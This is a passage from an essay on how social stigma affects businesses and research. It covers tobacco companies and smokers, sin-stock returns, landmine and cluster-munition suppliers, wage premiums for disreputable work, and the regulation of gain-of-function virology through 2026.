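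These products are probably much less harmful than cigarettes, so the change could improve public health. But the companies still promote cigarettes heavily in the United States. *Marketing expenditures and industry transformation* (2026) finds that cigarette marketing spending per pack rose between 2010 and 2022, despite the firms' stated intention to move away from cigarettes. Based on the FTC's totals, it rose from about 57 cents to 92 cents a pack, an increase well above inflation.

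Tobacco companies have stayed profitable while selling fewer cigarettes, and their shares have often earned good returns. In 2024 Altria shipped about a tenth fewer cigarettes than the year before but earned slightly more from smoking products because it raised prices. Much the same happened in the first nine months of 2025. Addicted customers will pay more for a product they are ashamed of, so a company can remain profitable after losing public respect and much of its sales volume.

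The American Lung Association reports that adult smoking fell from 23.3 percent in 2000 to 9.9 percent in 2024, and youth smoking from 28.5 percent in 2001 to 3.5 percent in 2023. It warns that the federal government weakened its tobacco prevention work in 2025. If the norm against smoking is now strong enough to last without much public spending, youth smoking should stay low over the next few years.

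### The shame that fell on smokers

Even when campaigners aimed their advertisements at tobacco executives, the stigma could fall on smokers, because people see smokers every day and rarely meet an executive. In Scotland the smoking rate fell from 28 percent in 2003 to 21 percent in 2016, according to *E‐cigarettes, vaping and performativity in the context of tobacco denormalisation*. The remaining smokers were concentrated in the poorest areas, and people who were already marginalized bore most of the stigma. Some came to think badly of themselves for smoking, and others were also ashamed of having tried to quit and failed.

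*Perceptions of Smoking Stigma Among African Americans* describes an American study in which white people who had smoked perceived more stigma than Black or Hispanic people did. The researchers suggested that officials may enforce smoking bans less strictly in Black and Hispanic neighborhoods, or that racial discrimination makes the stigma of smoking seem minor by comparison. Smokers may therefore feel less shame where smoking is still common, even if outsiders look down on them more.

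The public-health scholars Ronald Bayer and Jennifer Stuber raised the ethical objection to stigmatizing smokers in 2006. During the AIDS epidemic, people in public health had learned that stigma harms the sick and can undermine prevention, and they came to see it as something to fight. Yet the campaign against tobacco had helped turn smokers into outcasts, and few people in the field seemed troubled by it. Bayer and Stuber asked whether this was a success and whether it had unacknowledged harms. One possible harm is that smokers who expect a lecture may hide the habit from a doctor or put off being tested for lung cancer.

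One reply is that smoking kills so many people, and so many of them are poor, that shame may be justified if it helps enough smokers quit. Bayer himself later wrote that public-health efforts that stigmatize people could sometimes be morally defensible. Some smokers agree. In *As for stigma?*, which reports interviews about lung cancer screening in Australia, one participant called the stigma created by tobacco control "a necessary evil", and another wondered whether it was a "worthwhile, discouraging stigma". But people who have absorbed a stigma may say this because they think they deserve it, so their agreement does little to justify it.

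The other reply is to shame only the company. This is fairer in principle, and the evidence on the "truth" campaign suggests that it can work. In practice, it is hard to shame the company without also shaming smokers, because an advertisement implying that only a fool would trust a tobacco company also insults its customers. Taxes avoid part of this problem because they do not depend on stigmatizing smokers. The US Surgeon General concluded in 2024 that higher prices reduce smoking more among poorer people than among richer ones, but poor smokers who do not quit have to pay the tax.

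## Investors, suppliers and staff: how stigma makes a business costlier

Cigarette companies could lose the public's respect and still keep their customers, because nicotine is addictive. But a company also depends on investors, suppliers and employees, who can more easily go elsewhere. If enough of them dislike being associated with a business, it has to offer more to the rest.

### How disapproval becomes a price

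Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) trace this idea to Adam Smith in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*. In 1776 Smith wrote that actors, opera singers and dancers earned "exorbitant rewards" partly because performing for money was disreputable, which kept many people out. He expected that if public opinion changed, more people would apply and the pay would fall. The extra pay is the workers' equivalent of the stigma premium that some investors demand.

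Suppose a company with a bad name has 60 posts to fill and 100 equally good candidates. To work there, the candidates would need premiums spread evenly from 0 to 50 percent above normal pay. Offering 10 percent extra would attract 20 of them, and offering 30 percent would attract 60. The company offers 30 percent and fills every post, and the 40 people who mind most go elsewhere. It gets as much work done as before, but its wage bill is 30 percent higher.

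Half of that extra money is more than the company needed to spend. The 60 recruits would have come for an average raise of 15 percent, but the company can't tell who objects, so it pays them all the same. Even a recruit with no objection gets a 30 percent raise because others object.

The effect of the wage premium depends on the business. If wages are a fifth of the company's costs, its total costs rise by 6 percent, which a firm with loyal customers can add to its prices. The premium also depends on the size of the talent pool. With 600 suitable candidates instead of 100, the company could fill its 60 posts for a premium of 5 percent. Stigma is therefore most expensive for a company that needs a large share of a small group of specialists.

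Output falls only if there is a further problem. The company may be unable to afford the premium, the most able people may stay away, or some people may refuse the job at any price. If 50 of the 100 candidates would never take the job, the company can fill at most 50 posts, whatever it pays.

Capital is easier to replace than staff. A few investors who don't mind the stigma can buy the shares that many others avoid, but a company that needs 60 engineers has to find 60 people willing to work there.

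### Shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling

The best-known evidence on the price of shunned shares comes from *The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009), which compares American companies that sold alcohol, tobacco or gambling with similar companies in other industries. Hong and Kacperczyk reasoned that pension funds, universities and religious bodies would avoid such shares because these institutions have to disclose their holdings and answer to members who might picket them. Individuals can own shares privately, and hedge funds look for cheap ones.

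Between 1980 and 2006, institutions held about 23 percent of the shares of these "sin" companies, compared with about 28 percent for similar companies. Mutual funds and independent investment advisers, a group that includes hedge funds, held no less than usual, so the gap came from the institutions most exposed to criticism. If institutions had avoided the shares because they were poor investments, the mutual funds and advisers should have avoided them too. Fewer of the analysts who write reports for large investors followed the companies, about 1.3 for a typical sin company compared with 1.7 for a similar company.

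The neglected shares also outperformed similar shares by 0.29 percentage points a month from 1965 to 2006, after Hong and Kacperczyk adjusted for other known predictors of returns. Tobacco shares might have raised this figure, since the lawsuits against the industry may have ended less badly than investors had feared. Without tobacco the advantage was 0.21 points a month, or about 2.5 percent a year. Hong and Kacperczyk found a similar advantage in Canada and seven large European markets, though the statistical evidence there was weaker. An extra 2.5 percent a year for twenty years would leave an investor with roughly 60 percent more money, which principled investors would have given up by staying away.

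The premium could also reflect legal risk, since companies that sell harmful products face more lawsuits and investors want compensation for that. Hong and Kacperczyk accept this but argue that social disapproval makes the lawsuits more likely. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi raised a more damaging objection in 2017. They argued that sin companies tend to be highly profitable and cautious about expanding, and that both traits go with high returns in any industry. When they adjusted for these traits, the premium disappeared. If they are right, investors who avoided tobacco missed the returns of a good business, but those who held it earned nothing extra for tolerating its reputation. The objection does not affect the ownership gap, which does not depend on returns.

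Even a real premium might do the companies little harm. A low share price costs a company money mainly when it sells new shares, and a mature cigarette maker pays for its investments out of profits and can also borrow. Hong and Kacperczyk found that the shares of sin companies were valued 15 to 20 percent lower than those of companies with similar characteristics, and that sin companies relied more on debt. They suggest that lenders attract less public attention than shareholders.

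The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen have argued that divestment barely affects what companies pay for capital. When some investors sell, others have to hold more of the shares, and they want a lower price for taking on the extra risk. If investors with 2 percent of all wealth sell their coal shares, everyone else has to hold about 2 percent more coal, which hardly changes their risk. If investors with half of all wealth sold, the rest would have to hold twice as much. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that the effect also depends on how much of the market the shunned companies make up and how closely their shares move with other shares. When the shares move closely together, buyers can replace some of their other shares with the shunned ones at little extra risk.

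Berk and van Binsbergen used realistic figures for all three and concluded that the effect is too small to change companies' real investment decisions, so they advise investors with moral concerns to keep their shares and vote. Hong and Kacperczyk, however, report that the premium they found matches other economists' models of how neglect affects share prices. The theorists evidently disagree about how reluctant the remaining investors are to hold more of a shunned company.

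The boycott of apartheid South Africa fits the skeptical view. Hong and Kacperczyk cite a 1999 study by Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, who found little discernible effect on the share prices of companies with South African operations, because those operations were a small part of each company's business. If the campus protests influenced South Africa, they probably did so through Congress rather than the stock market.

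### American companies that supplied mine parts

A company has little reason to defend a product that contributes little to its profits. In 1996 and 1997, American campaigners used this against the suppliers of parts for antipersonnel mines.

No American company made a mine from start to finish. The Pentagon usually hired one large contractor, which bought chips, resistors and plastic parts from many other firms, and workers often assembled the mines in government-owned factories. Human Rights Watch traced the suppliers through contract records, freedom of information requests and invoices from a lawsuit, and its *Exposing the Source* (1997) named 47 companies. Before publication, it wrote to each company about a coming publicity campaign, which it openly described as "aimed at stigmatizing companies", and asked the company to renounce any future role in making mines.

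A film shot in Cambodia in 1995 showed a Khmer Rouge guerrilla opening a Chinese mine that contained a Motorola chip. The company began an internal investigation, and in May 1996 Human Rights Watch told it that its parts were also in two American mine systems. Motorola confirmed this, and in July it promised to do "everything reasonably possible" to avoid knowingly selling parts for antipersonnel mines. It also sent its plants a forty-page guide to the new policy.

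By April 1997, 17 of the 47 companies had renounced involvement in making antipersonnel mines. Several used Motorola's wording almost exactly, and the president of TLSI, a New York electronics firm, endorsed Motorola's policy. Another 17 declined and 13 never replied in writing. Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines* reports that two more companies had joined by the end of the year, and that one changed its position after the researchers wrote to the holdouts again in 2000. General Electric, Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Alliant Techsystems still had not renounced involvement.

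So many firms were willing to leave because mines brought them too little income to justify the bad publicity. If mine parts bring in 0.1 percent of a company's sales, and bad publicity would drive away one in 500 of its other customers, the company saves money by dropping the parts. Human Rights Watch found no American company that earned a significant share of its income from mines. Some managers had not known that their products were used in mines. By contrast, Alliant Techsystems, which won $336 million in contracts for antipersonnel and antitank mines between 1985 and 1995, defended its record. Its chief executive called it irresponsible to imply that companies such as his had contributed to the world's landmine problem.

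Some companies with little at stake still declined to renounce mines publicly. Raytheon had been only a minor supplier of transistors and had since sold that business, but it declined because it did not generally make formal renunciations. AAI, a defense contractor in Maryland, told the campaigners that it had no intention of making mines, then asked them not to list it among the companies that had renounced them. For a firm that depended on the Pentagon, publicly condemning one of the Pentagon's weapons may have seemed riskier than being associated with mines. Motorola, which sold pagers and phones to the public, had more to fear from that association.

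Dyno Nobel, an explosives maker in Utah, changed its position on landmine components because of its owner. It first wrote that a legitimate need might lead it to supply them again. But the Norwegian government, which had banned mine production at home, held a majority of the shares in its parent company, and Norwegian journalists asked whether the government would let an American subsidiary get around the ban. Within days Dyno Nobel promised never to make mine components. A controlling shareholder that answered to voters had changed the company's policy without selling any shares.

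The pledges cost the companies very little, however. The last American contracts for antipersonnel mines had finished by late 1996, and the Pentagon had no plans to buy more until at least 2004. Most of the 17 companies therefore had no orders to give up, and the campaign did not end production. The clearest exception is Plastic Products, a small Minnesota firm that told its customer it would stop molding mine parts and return the tooling.

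No new orders followed, so nobody knows whether the promises would hold if the Pentagon wanted mines again. Some may no longer bind anyone. Motorola, for example, made the best-known pledge but spun off its chip business in 2004 and no longer makes the chips. The Pentagon loosened its landmine policy in December 2025, which makes a test of the promises more likely.

### Cluster munitions: companies leave and a state firm takes over

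The makers of cluster munitions are a better test because they still had customers. The United States has never joined the 2008 convention that bans these weapons, but Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* dates the country's last budget for new ones to 2007, after which American companies made them only for foreign buyers.

One of those companies was Textron, which also owned Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters and had annual sales of about $13 billion. Its Sensor Fuzed Weapon scattered submunitions designed to find and destroy vehicles, and researchers from Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International documented that a Saudi-led coalition had used it in Yemen. In May 2016 the US government blocked further transfers to Saudi Arabia because of attacks in or near civilian areas. In June the House of Representatives rejected a proposal to suspend such transfers by law, by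 216 votes to 204, with 40 Republicans in favor of the suspension (Human Rights Watch 2016). On August 30 Textron's board decided to end production.

Textron gave commercial reasons for ending its production of cluster munitions. Its *Form 8-K* (2016), a report to financial regulators, cited "reduced orders". It said that the weapon sold mainly to foreign customers, and that the political environment had made it hard to get the approval each sale needed from the administration and Congress. Campaigners put more weight on investors. Stop Explosive Investments' *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions* (2016) reports that many investors, especially in Europe, had excluded the company because of the weapon, although 49 financial institutions still had about $12.4 billion invested in Textron.

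The timing supports Textron's account. Campaigners had pressed investors for years, but the company gave up the weapon three months after the government blocked its sales. Stigma still seems to have affected Textron, mainly through the officials who had to approve its exports. Members of Congress objected to the sales partly because most of America's allies had banned the weapon and newspapers were reporting what it did in Yemen.

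Textron made its last delivery of cluster bombs in 2017, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production*. Orbital ATK, the successor to Alliant Techsystems, which had refused to renounce landmines, also stopped. Northrop Grumman then bought Orbital ATK and inherited a contract to test the shelf life of the government's old cluster munitions. In January 2021 it announced that it was giving up that work too, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Contractor Distances Itself from Cluster Munitions* (2021).

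In Israel, pressure from investors worked within weeks. Elbit Systems, a private arms company, completed its purchase of the state-owned IMI Systems, which made cluster munitions, in late 2018. The British bank HSBC sold its Elbit shares. According to JTA, the bank said it did not invest in companies linked to cluster munitions and was not joining the boycott of Israel. Elbit replied that it made no such weapons, but in January 2019 it confirmed that IMI would stop making them. Stop Explosive Investments' *Elbit Systems confirms cluster munitions exit* credits the banks for this decision.

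Elbit's decision is consistent with Berk and van Binsbergen's argument, which concerns the cost of capital. Public exclusion by a bank may worry a company for other reasons, such as what its foreign customers will think. Elbit had also just bought the cluster munitions business and could drop it without changing its main products.

The weapon itself survived. IMI had developed the M999 artillery shell, which Israel passed to Tomer, a new state-owned company, and the US Army adopted the shell as the XM1208. The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) first reported that the Pentagon had agreed in September 2025 to pay Tomer $210 million for it over three years. The contract allows purchases of up to $829.1 million, and HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists it as awarded without competition.

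Unlike the companies that left, Tomer is owned solely by the Israeli government, so no bank can sell its shares in protest. The weapon was a sideline for Textron but is a large part of Tomer's business. The first order alone is worth more than Tomer's $173 million in sales the previous year. According to The Intercept, a 2024 Army publication also names Elbit as a production partner for the shell, despite Elbit's promise to respect the convention. Neither Elbit nor the Army answered questions about this.

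Mines Action Canada (2026), presenting that year's *Cluster Munition Monitor*, confirms that Israel has resumed producing cluster munitions, six years after announcing that its last known manufacturer had stopped. It also reports evidence that the United States intends to resume production. In December 2025 the Army looked for American companies able to produce 30,000 cluster shells a year. No American company currently makes cluster munitions, according to Basmaci and Chappell's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy*. If established contractors refuse the work, the stigma will have held among the companies that campaigners could reach, but if they compete for it, the earlier exits will look more like a response to weak demand.

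Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the purchase weakens the stigma, and it probably does, since the Pentagon is openly buying again. The Army defends the new shell on the grounds that its nine bomblets explode in the air and that it expects fewer than 1 percent to fail. This answers the factual charge that duds kill civilians after a war, but the makers of an earlier Israeli bomblet claimed a failure rate below 0.1 percent, and researchers in Lebanon found a rate of about 10 percent.

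The stigma may also have made the weapon more expensive. A buyer with only one possible supplier has little bargaining power, and the Pentagon once had several domestic suppliers. But the price of each shell is not public, and competition between American firms might have been limited anyway. There is stronger evidence that stigma changed who makes the weapon than that it changed the price.

### Pay for disreputable work

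Shame should matter more to employees than to investors, because a job takes up most of a person's day and is often the first thing strangers ask about. In 1996 the economist Robert Frank found that Cornell University graduates earned more in occupations and firms with a poor reputation for social responsibility. He also asked students to choose between imaginary jobs with the same duties. Most said they would rather write advertisements for the American Cancer Society than for Camel cigarettes, and would want considerably more pay to switch.

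Schneider and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger group, using the Swiss Labor Force Survey for 2010 to 2016. To find out which industries people consider immoral, they first asked 177 students to rate a list that included tobacco, weapons, gambling and banking. They worried that they might have unconsciously picked industries that suited their theory, so they had research assistants who didn't know the study's purpose draw up a second list of 50. Another 45 students and 303 people from the general Swiss population rated that list, and the two groups largely agreed.

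Industries that people rated as less moral paid more. On the first list, an industry rated one standard deviation less moral than another, a typical gap, paid 14.8 percent more. On the second list, the difference was 7.4 percent using the students' ratings and 9.1 percent using the general population's. For someone earning 80,000 francs a year, that is roughly 6,000 to 12,000 francs. These figures account for workers' age, experience, managerial duties and other factors.

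Comparisons of pay across industries don't account for everything that makes jobs differ. People rated money lending as immoral, for example, but lenders may pay well because the work is profitable or demands long hours. To isolate the moral side of a job, the researchers created two jobs in a laboratory that were alike in every other way.

In the first experiment, groups of six people competed over 15 rounds to work as advisers for computer-simulated firms. The adviser recommended one of ten options to a client outside the laboratory. Nine of the options paid the client one franc and added one child's malaria treatment to a UNICEF donation. The tenth paid the client nothing and took a treatment away. In some groups the adviser had to recommend one of the good options, while in the others the adviser had to recommend the bad one and state in writing that it would save the most children. The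 money was real, and clients followed the advice 84 percent of the time.

Advisers named the wage they wanted, and the computer hired the cheapest. The two jobs took the same effort, so if nobody had minded lying, the wage should have settled between 2.5 and 2.9 francs in both, but it stayed substantially higher for the dishonest job. The difference persisted with practice, even though watching others take the money round after round might have worn down people's scruples.

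Before the market in the experiment opened, everyone played a game in which they could lie for money at someone else's expense. People who lied more readily got more of the dishonest jobs, but no more of the honest ones. This is the same sorting as in the example of the 100 candidates, where the company ends up with the people who mind least.

People might avoid harmful work because they want to prevent the harm or simply because they don't want to be part of it. In the first experiment, either motive was a reason to refuse, because a firm that found no adviser sent its client no bad advice. Schneider and colleagues designed a second experiment to separate the two motives. The number of jobs was fixed, so anyone who refused one would be replaced, and whoever took a job could give up some money to reduce the harm it did. A person who cared only about consequences should have been as eager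 to take the harmful job as a helpful one, since either offered a chance to do some good.

The more scrupulous people avoided the harmful job anyway. The researchers conclude that people dislike taking part in immoral work, regardless of whether they wish to reduce the harm it does. The same reluctance would keep someone who hates smoking from joining a tobacco company to develop a less harmful product.

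It is less clear how much of this premium was due to stigma. The researchers made jobs public by showing each worker's photograph beside his or her record. But in a separate check, participants failed to recognize the others in the room 99 percent of the time, so few had to worry about what acquaintances would think. The premium probably came mostly from people's own consciences. Outside the laboratory, disapproval from parents, friends and future employers could make it larger. But it is easier to refuse a few francs for telling a clear lie than to turn down a career in an industry whose harms are open to argument.

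Evidence from actual recruitment is thinner. According to Schneider and colleagues, British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International both told shareholders in 2015 that their image made it hard to recruit. Companies list many possible problems in such reports to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the statements show that managers had considered the problem but don't establish that posts stayed empty. The researchers also cite a 2019 CNBC report that Facebook struggled to attract top candidates after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the personal data of millions of users. Yet Facebook's workforce grew by about a quarter in 2019, as the theory predicts for a rich company, which can still hire when recruitment becomes harder.

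The effect of stigma on oil companies' recruitment is hard to separate from the effect of business conditions. The number of Americans studying petroleum engineering fell by more than half in the years after oil prices collapsed in 2014. Students may have been ashamed of the industry, but they had also watched it lay off many thousands of people. Schneider and colleagues cite a broader study by Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2021), which found that firms with better environmental ratings paid lower wages, even for the same occupation. A field experiment by Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) found that a firm attracted many more applicants when it advertised its work as socially oriented. Both findings concern the attraction of good causes, which should help a respectable competitor to hire but does not establish that a disreputable firm goes short of staff.

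Sorting could also make a stigmatized business more harmful, if the people most likely to object to a dangerous shortcut stay away. Schneider and colleagues raise this possibility, but in their second experiment, people in the harmful job gave up money to reduce the harm more often than people in the helpful job gave up money to increase the benefit. The researchers suggest that higher pay made them more generous, or that they were trying to make amends. This counts against the idea that only callous people take such work, but it does not establish that sorting is harmless. The experiment compared people in two different jobs, and the more scrupulous people who stayed away from the harmful one might have reduced the harm even more.

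## Gain-of-function research: disapproval inside a scientific field

The best-informed critics of virologists who make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them are other scientists. Since 2011, biologists and epidemiologists have argued over whether some of their colleagues' experiments should happen at all, whereas the campaigners against gas, mines and cigarettes were mostly outsiders. Scientists review one another's papers and grant applications, so a colleague's disapproval can damage a career. American virologists also depend heavily on one funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so when one of them drops an experiment, it is hard to tell whether the reason is shame or the loss of a grant.

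### Why the experiments divide virologists

Virologists use the term "gain-of-function" for a wide range of work, much of it low-risk. The dispute is over the few experiments that could make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who advised the US government on such experiments, estimates that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do them, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*.

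Supporters argue that viruses are changing in nature anyway, and that the next pandemic flu may need only a few more changes to spread among people. If scientists know which changes matter, health officials can pick out the most threatening viruses they find in animals and start on vaccines early. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the first disputed studies, said the work had already shown that countries should keep stockpiles of bird flu vaccine. Others argue more generally that nobody can predict which research will turn out to be useful.

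Critics reply that laboratory accidents happen and that one involving these pathogens might spread widely. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, which few people would accept from any other kind of laboratory. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch made a similar argument in 2014, using data on how often laboratory workers catch the pathogens they study. Some prominent virologists answered that he had misread the data and overstated the risk. Lipsitch also doubts the benefits, because the same genetic change may have different effects in different flu strains, and he thinks safer methods could answer many of the same questions. Other critics worry that terrorists could use the published results.

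For *High Risk Research* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed the literature and interviewed eight experts. It found broad agreement that the research carries risks and has added to scientific knowledge. The experts split four to four on whether the research had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. None of the sources GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely come from this research, although one of the eight experts was convinced that Covid-19 had.

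Both camps accept that some experiments should not be done. In 2023 Felicia Goodrum and dozens of other virologists defended their field in *Virology under the Microscope*, but conceded that there are "clearly experiments where the risks outweigh the benefits". The two camps disagree about which experiments those are, who should decide, and how much to value knowledge that has no immediate use.

### A pause the researchers chose

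In 2011 two teams, Kawaoka's and one in the Netherlands, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily from person to person. Imperiale and other government advisers first recommended publishing the teams' papers with some details removed. In 2012, after a meeting with senior health officials, they voted to let both appear in full.

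In January 2012 the leading researchers on the virus announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they later extended to about a year. No law required the pause, and their funders had not withdrawn money, so it is the clearest case in the dispute of scientists changing their conduct because of what other people thought. It also covered both American and foreign laboratories, which a US funding rule could not have done so easily.

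When the researchers paused their work, they did not concede that it was wrong. According to Shea (2014), in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, they maintained that it was safe and that they had taken all the necessary precautions. They wanted time to explain its value and to let governments settle the rules, and they may have expected harsher rules if they carried on. Work resumed in 2013. Disapproval from colleagues and the public delayed the experiments but did not make the researchers ashamed of them.

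### 2014: the government withholds money

In July 2014 Lipsitch helped bring together about 20 people, mostly academics, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to discuss the safety of gain-of-function research. Some wanted a moratorium, and others thought that would be hostile to science. They settled on a short statement that scientists should curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until the risks and benefits had been carefully assessed, and hundreds of scientists signed it. A rival group of virologists also collected hundreds of signatures in defense of the field.

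In the same weeks, the public learned that dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) might have been exposed to anthrax, that the CDC had shipped a dangerous flu virus by mistake, and that forgotten vials of smallpox had turned up on the NIH campus. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they made it much harder to claim that government laboratories never make mistakes.

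In October the Obama administration stopped new funding for experiments meant to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The NIH institute that paid for most of this work sent letters to at least 14 institutions, covering 18 grants or contracts. The institute had issued 1,008 grants in fiscal year 2013, so the pause affected a narrow field. The government asked privately funded scientists to stop voluntarily. It hoped to settle on a new policy within a year, but doing so took three.

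The pause changed conduct through funding, since laboratories with federal grants had no choice. Scientific critics probably helped make the pause acceptable to officials, as in the lawmakers' route described earlier, and the pause resembled what the Cambridge statement had asked for. But the accidents became public in the same weeks as the statement, so it is hard to tell how much other scientists' disapproval contributed.

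The pause also affected scientists outside the disputed area. Several virologists told Undark that officials had held up influenza projects that later turned out to be low-risk. Seema Lakdawala, who opened her own laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh in 2015, chose to do less work with dangerous pathogens. In 2017 the university's biosafety officers brought police to confiscate a shipment of weakened bird flu viruses. She hired a lawyer after a call from the FBI. By her account, the university finally accepted that the viruses weren't dangerous. The university told Undark that it had followed all proper procedures.

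### A review system that few projects reached

In 2017 the Trump administration lifted the pause. A committee in the Department of Health and Human Services would review proposals for the riskiest work before NIH could fund them. The department kept the committee's membership secret.

By July 2025 NIH had referred only four projects to the committee, according to GAO. Researchers changed three of them to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no money. The number is small partly because few laboratories do such work, but applicants could also avoid review by removing the part of a proposal that would trigger it. According to a 2023 *New York Times* report carried by the NZ Herald, some scientists had shelved proposals because they feared a long review. The committee's records therefore don't show most of whatever effect it had.

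One of the four projects came from Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University. In 2018 he proposed to test whether changes he had noticed in another bird flu virus, H7N9, helped it spread between ferrets. According to Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024), he reasoned that if they did, health officials who saw the changes in wild viruses would know the danger had grown. Expert reviewers recommended the study for funding, and in February 2020, Sutton says, the secret committee was satisfied apart from a few clarifications. By that summer Covid-19 had arrived, and his contact at NIH told him by phone that the agency would not pay for the ferret work and mentioned the amount of controversy in the news.

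If Sutton's account is right, public suspicion stopped a study that had passed every scientific and safety check. An NIH official said instead that the proposal needed further review and arrived near the busy end of the financial year. In 2021 NIH funded a modified version that used a weakened virus and no live animals, which Sutton called less risky but also less informative. He has since stopped proposing gain-of-function experiments, citing the burden of dealing with the rules rather than embarrassment.

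### Covid-19 and the spread of suspicion

The pandemic began in Wuhan, where a virology institute had used NIH money to study coronaviruses. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal market or a laboratory accident, and no public evidence shows that the institute had a virus that could have become the pandemic one. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes how the dispute over origins moved a long-running argument among experts into the culture wars. It remains there, and in July 2026 Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had funded the ferret studies, declined to answer dozens of questions from senators about his handling of the pandemic, as AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026) reports.

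Suspicion now extended to scientists who did no gain-of-function research. In 2021 the US Agency for International Development announced a $125 million program to collect unknown animal viruses around the world. Its scientists proposed no gain-of-function experiments and would not work in China. Two senior Republican senators demanded that the agency stop the project, and in 2023 it cancelled the funding before fieldwork began. In Peru, the microbiologist Pablo Tsukayama had to dismiss four scientists. The senators' hostility was probably not the only cause of the cancellation. Some officials had also doubted the program because collecting viruses can infect the collectors and might help someone make a weapon.

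EcoHealth Alliance, the New York nonprofit that had passed NIH money to the Wuhan institute, lost its grant in 2020 under pressure from President Trump. NIH restarted the grant three years later at $576,000 a year, without the experiments that combined parts of different bat viruses, according to Science's *NIH restarts bat virus grant suspended 3 years ago*. In 2024 the Biden administration suspended the group's grants again and proposed to bar it from federal funding, after members of both parties criticized how it reported on its work.

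One virologist told *The New York Times* that his university's administrators had asked him to remove his name from a study he had done with colleagues in China. This is a clear case of stigma, because the work was already finished and removing his name would only hide his association with it. The 2024 commentary *Dual-use research and research using enhanced pathogens in high-income countries* partly blames scientists who did riskier work for the stigma their colleagues face. It points out that most virologists gain nothing from light regulation of a few laboratories, yet the public suspects them too when their professional society defends those laboratories.

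### From suspension to ban

On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and to suspend it elsewhere until there was a new policy. The order's definition lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and applies when the work could have significant consequences for society. NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) gave grant holders less than two weeks to check their own projects and ruled out exceptions.

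By late July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. At least 22 of them concerned tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group's *TAG statement on suspension of TB funding over White House gain-of-function fictions* (2025). The group, which campaigns for research on the disease, objected that most of these studies used common techniques to study how the bacterium already resists drugs. It also cited a *Washington Post* report that NIH's deputy director had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers considered safe. The American Society for Microbiology (2025) wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organizations, expressing alarm.

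Campaigners against landmines were condemning something anyone could recognize, but "gain-of-function" had become a term of abuse without a clear boundary. Officials could therefore apply it to tuberculosis research that almost nobody had set out to condemn. Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* even suggests that the order's terms could stop a high school biology class.

In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* set the permanent rules. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of the seven outcomes. A new independent board must review borderline projects. Scientists must declare in writing whether their work is covered, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that work is not covered. A scientist or university that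 breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

The opening of the U.S. policy on high-risk life sciences research sounds like a taboo, since it describes research that should not be undertaken "domestically or abroad in any circumstance". But a footnote allows officials to weigh the research's possible contribution to medicines and vaccines against its danger, which a taboo would rule out. *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the NIH director's announcement (Bhattacharya, 2026), presents the ban as a matter of safety and national security and stresses that reviewers will be independent.

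CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a microbiology society official who would rather invest in safer laboratories and better training than prohibit research. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes two infection-prevention specialists who are also critical. One asks what gap in the existing safeguards another oversight committee would fill. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the wording is too vague.

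The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), work that the agency had already flagged stays paused until the agency issues guidance and the review board is set up. Universities have until January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

Funding rules and penalties are now the main restraints on this research, so compliance with the policy will be weak evidence of the effect of stigma. Privately funded laboratories would be a better test, because the ban does not cover them and extending it would require new legislation. Nobody has yet had a good count of their work, but universities that take federal money will have to report any privately funded research of this kind every year, which may produce the first figures.

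### How much scientists changed

The best measurement of how condemnation affects researchers comes from outside virology. In 2003 a Republican congressman tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for studies of sexual behavior, and failed by two votes. A few months later a congressional aide mistakenly sent NIH a list of more than 250 grants, mostly on sex and drug use, that a conservative Christian group had compiled. NIH defended all of the research and cancelled no grants. The researchers were therefore publicly condemned without losing any money, which has rarely happened to virologists.

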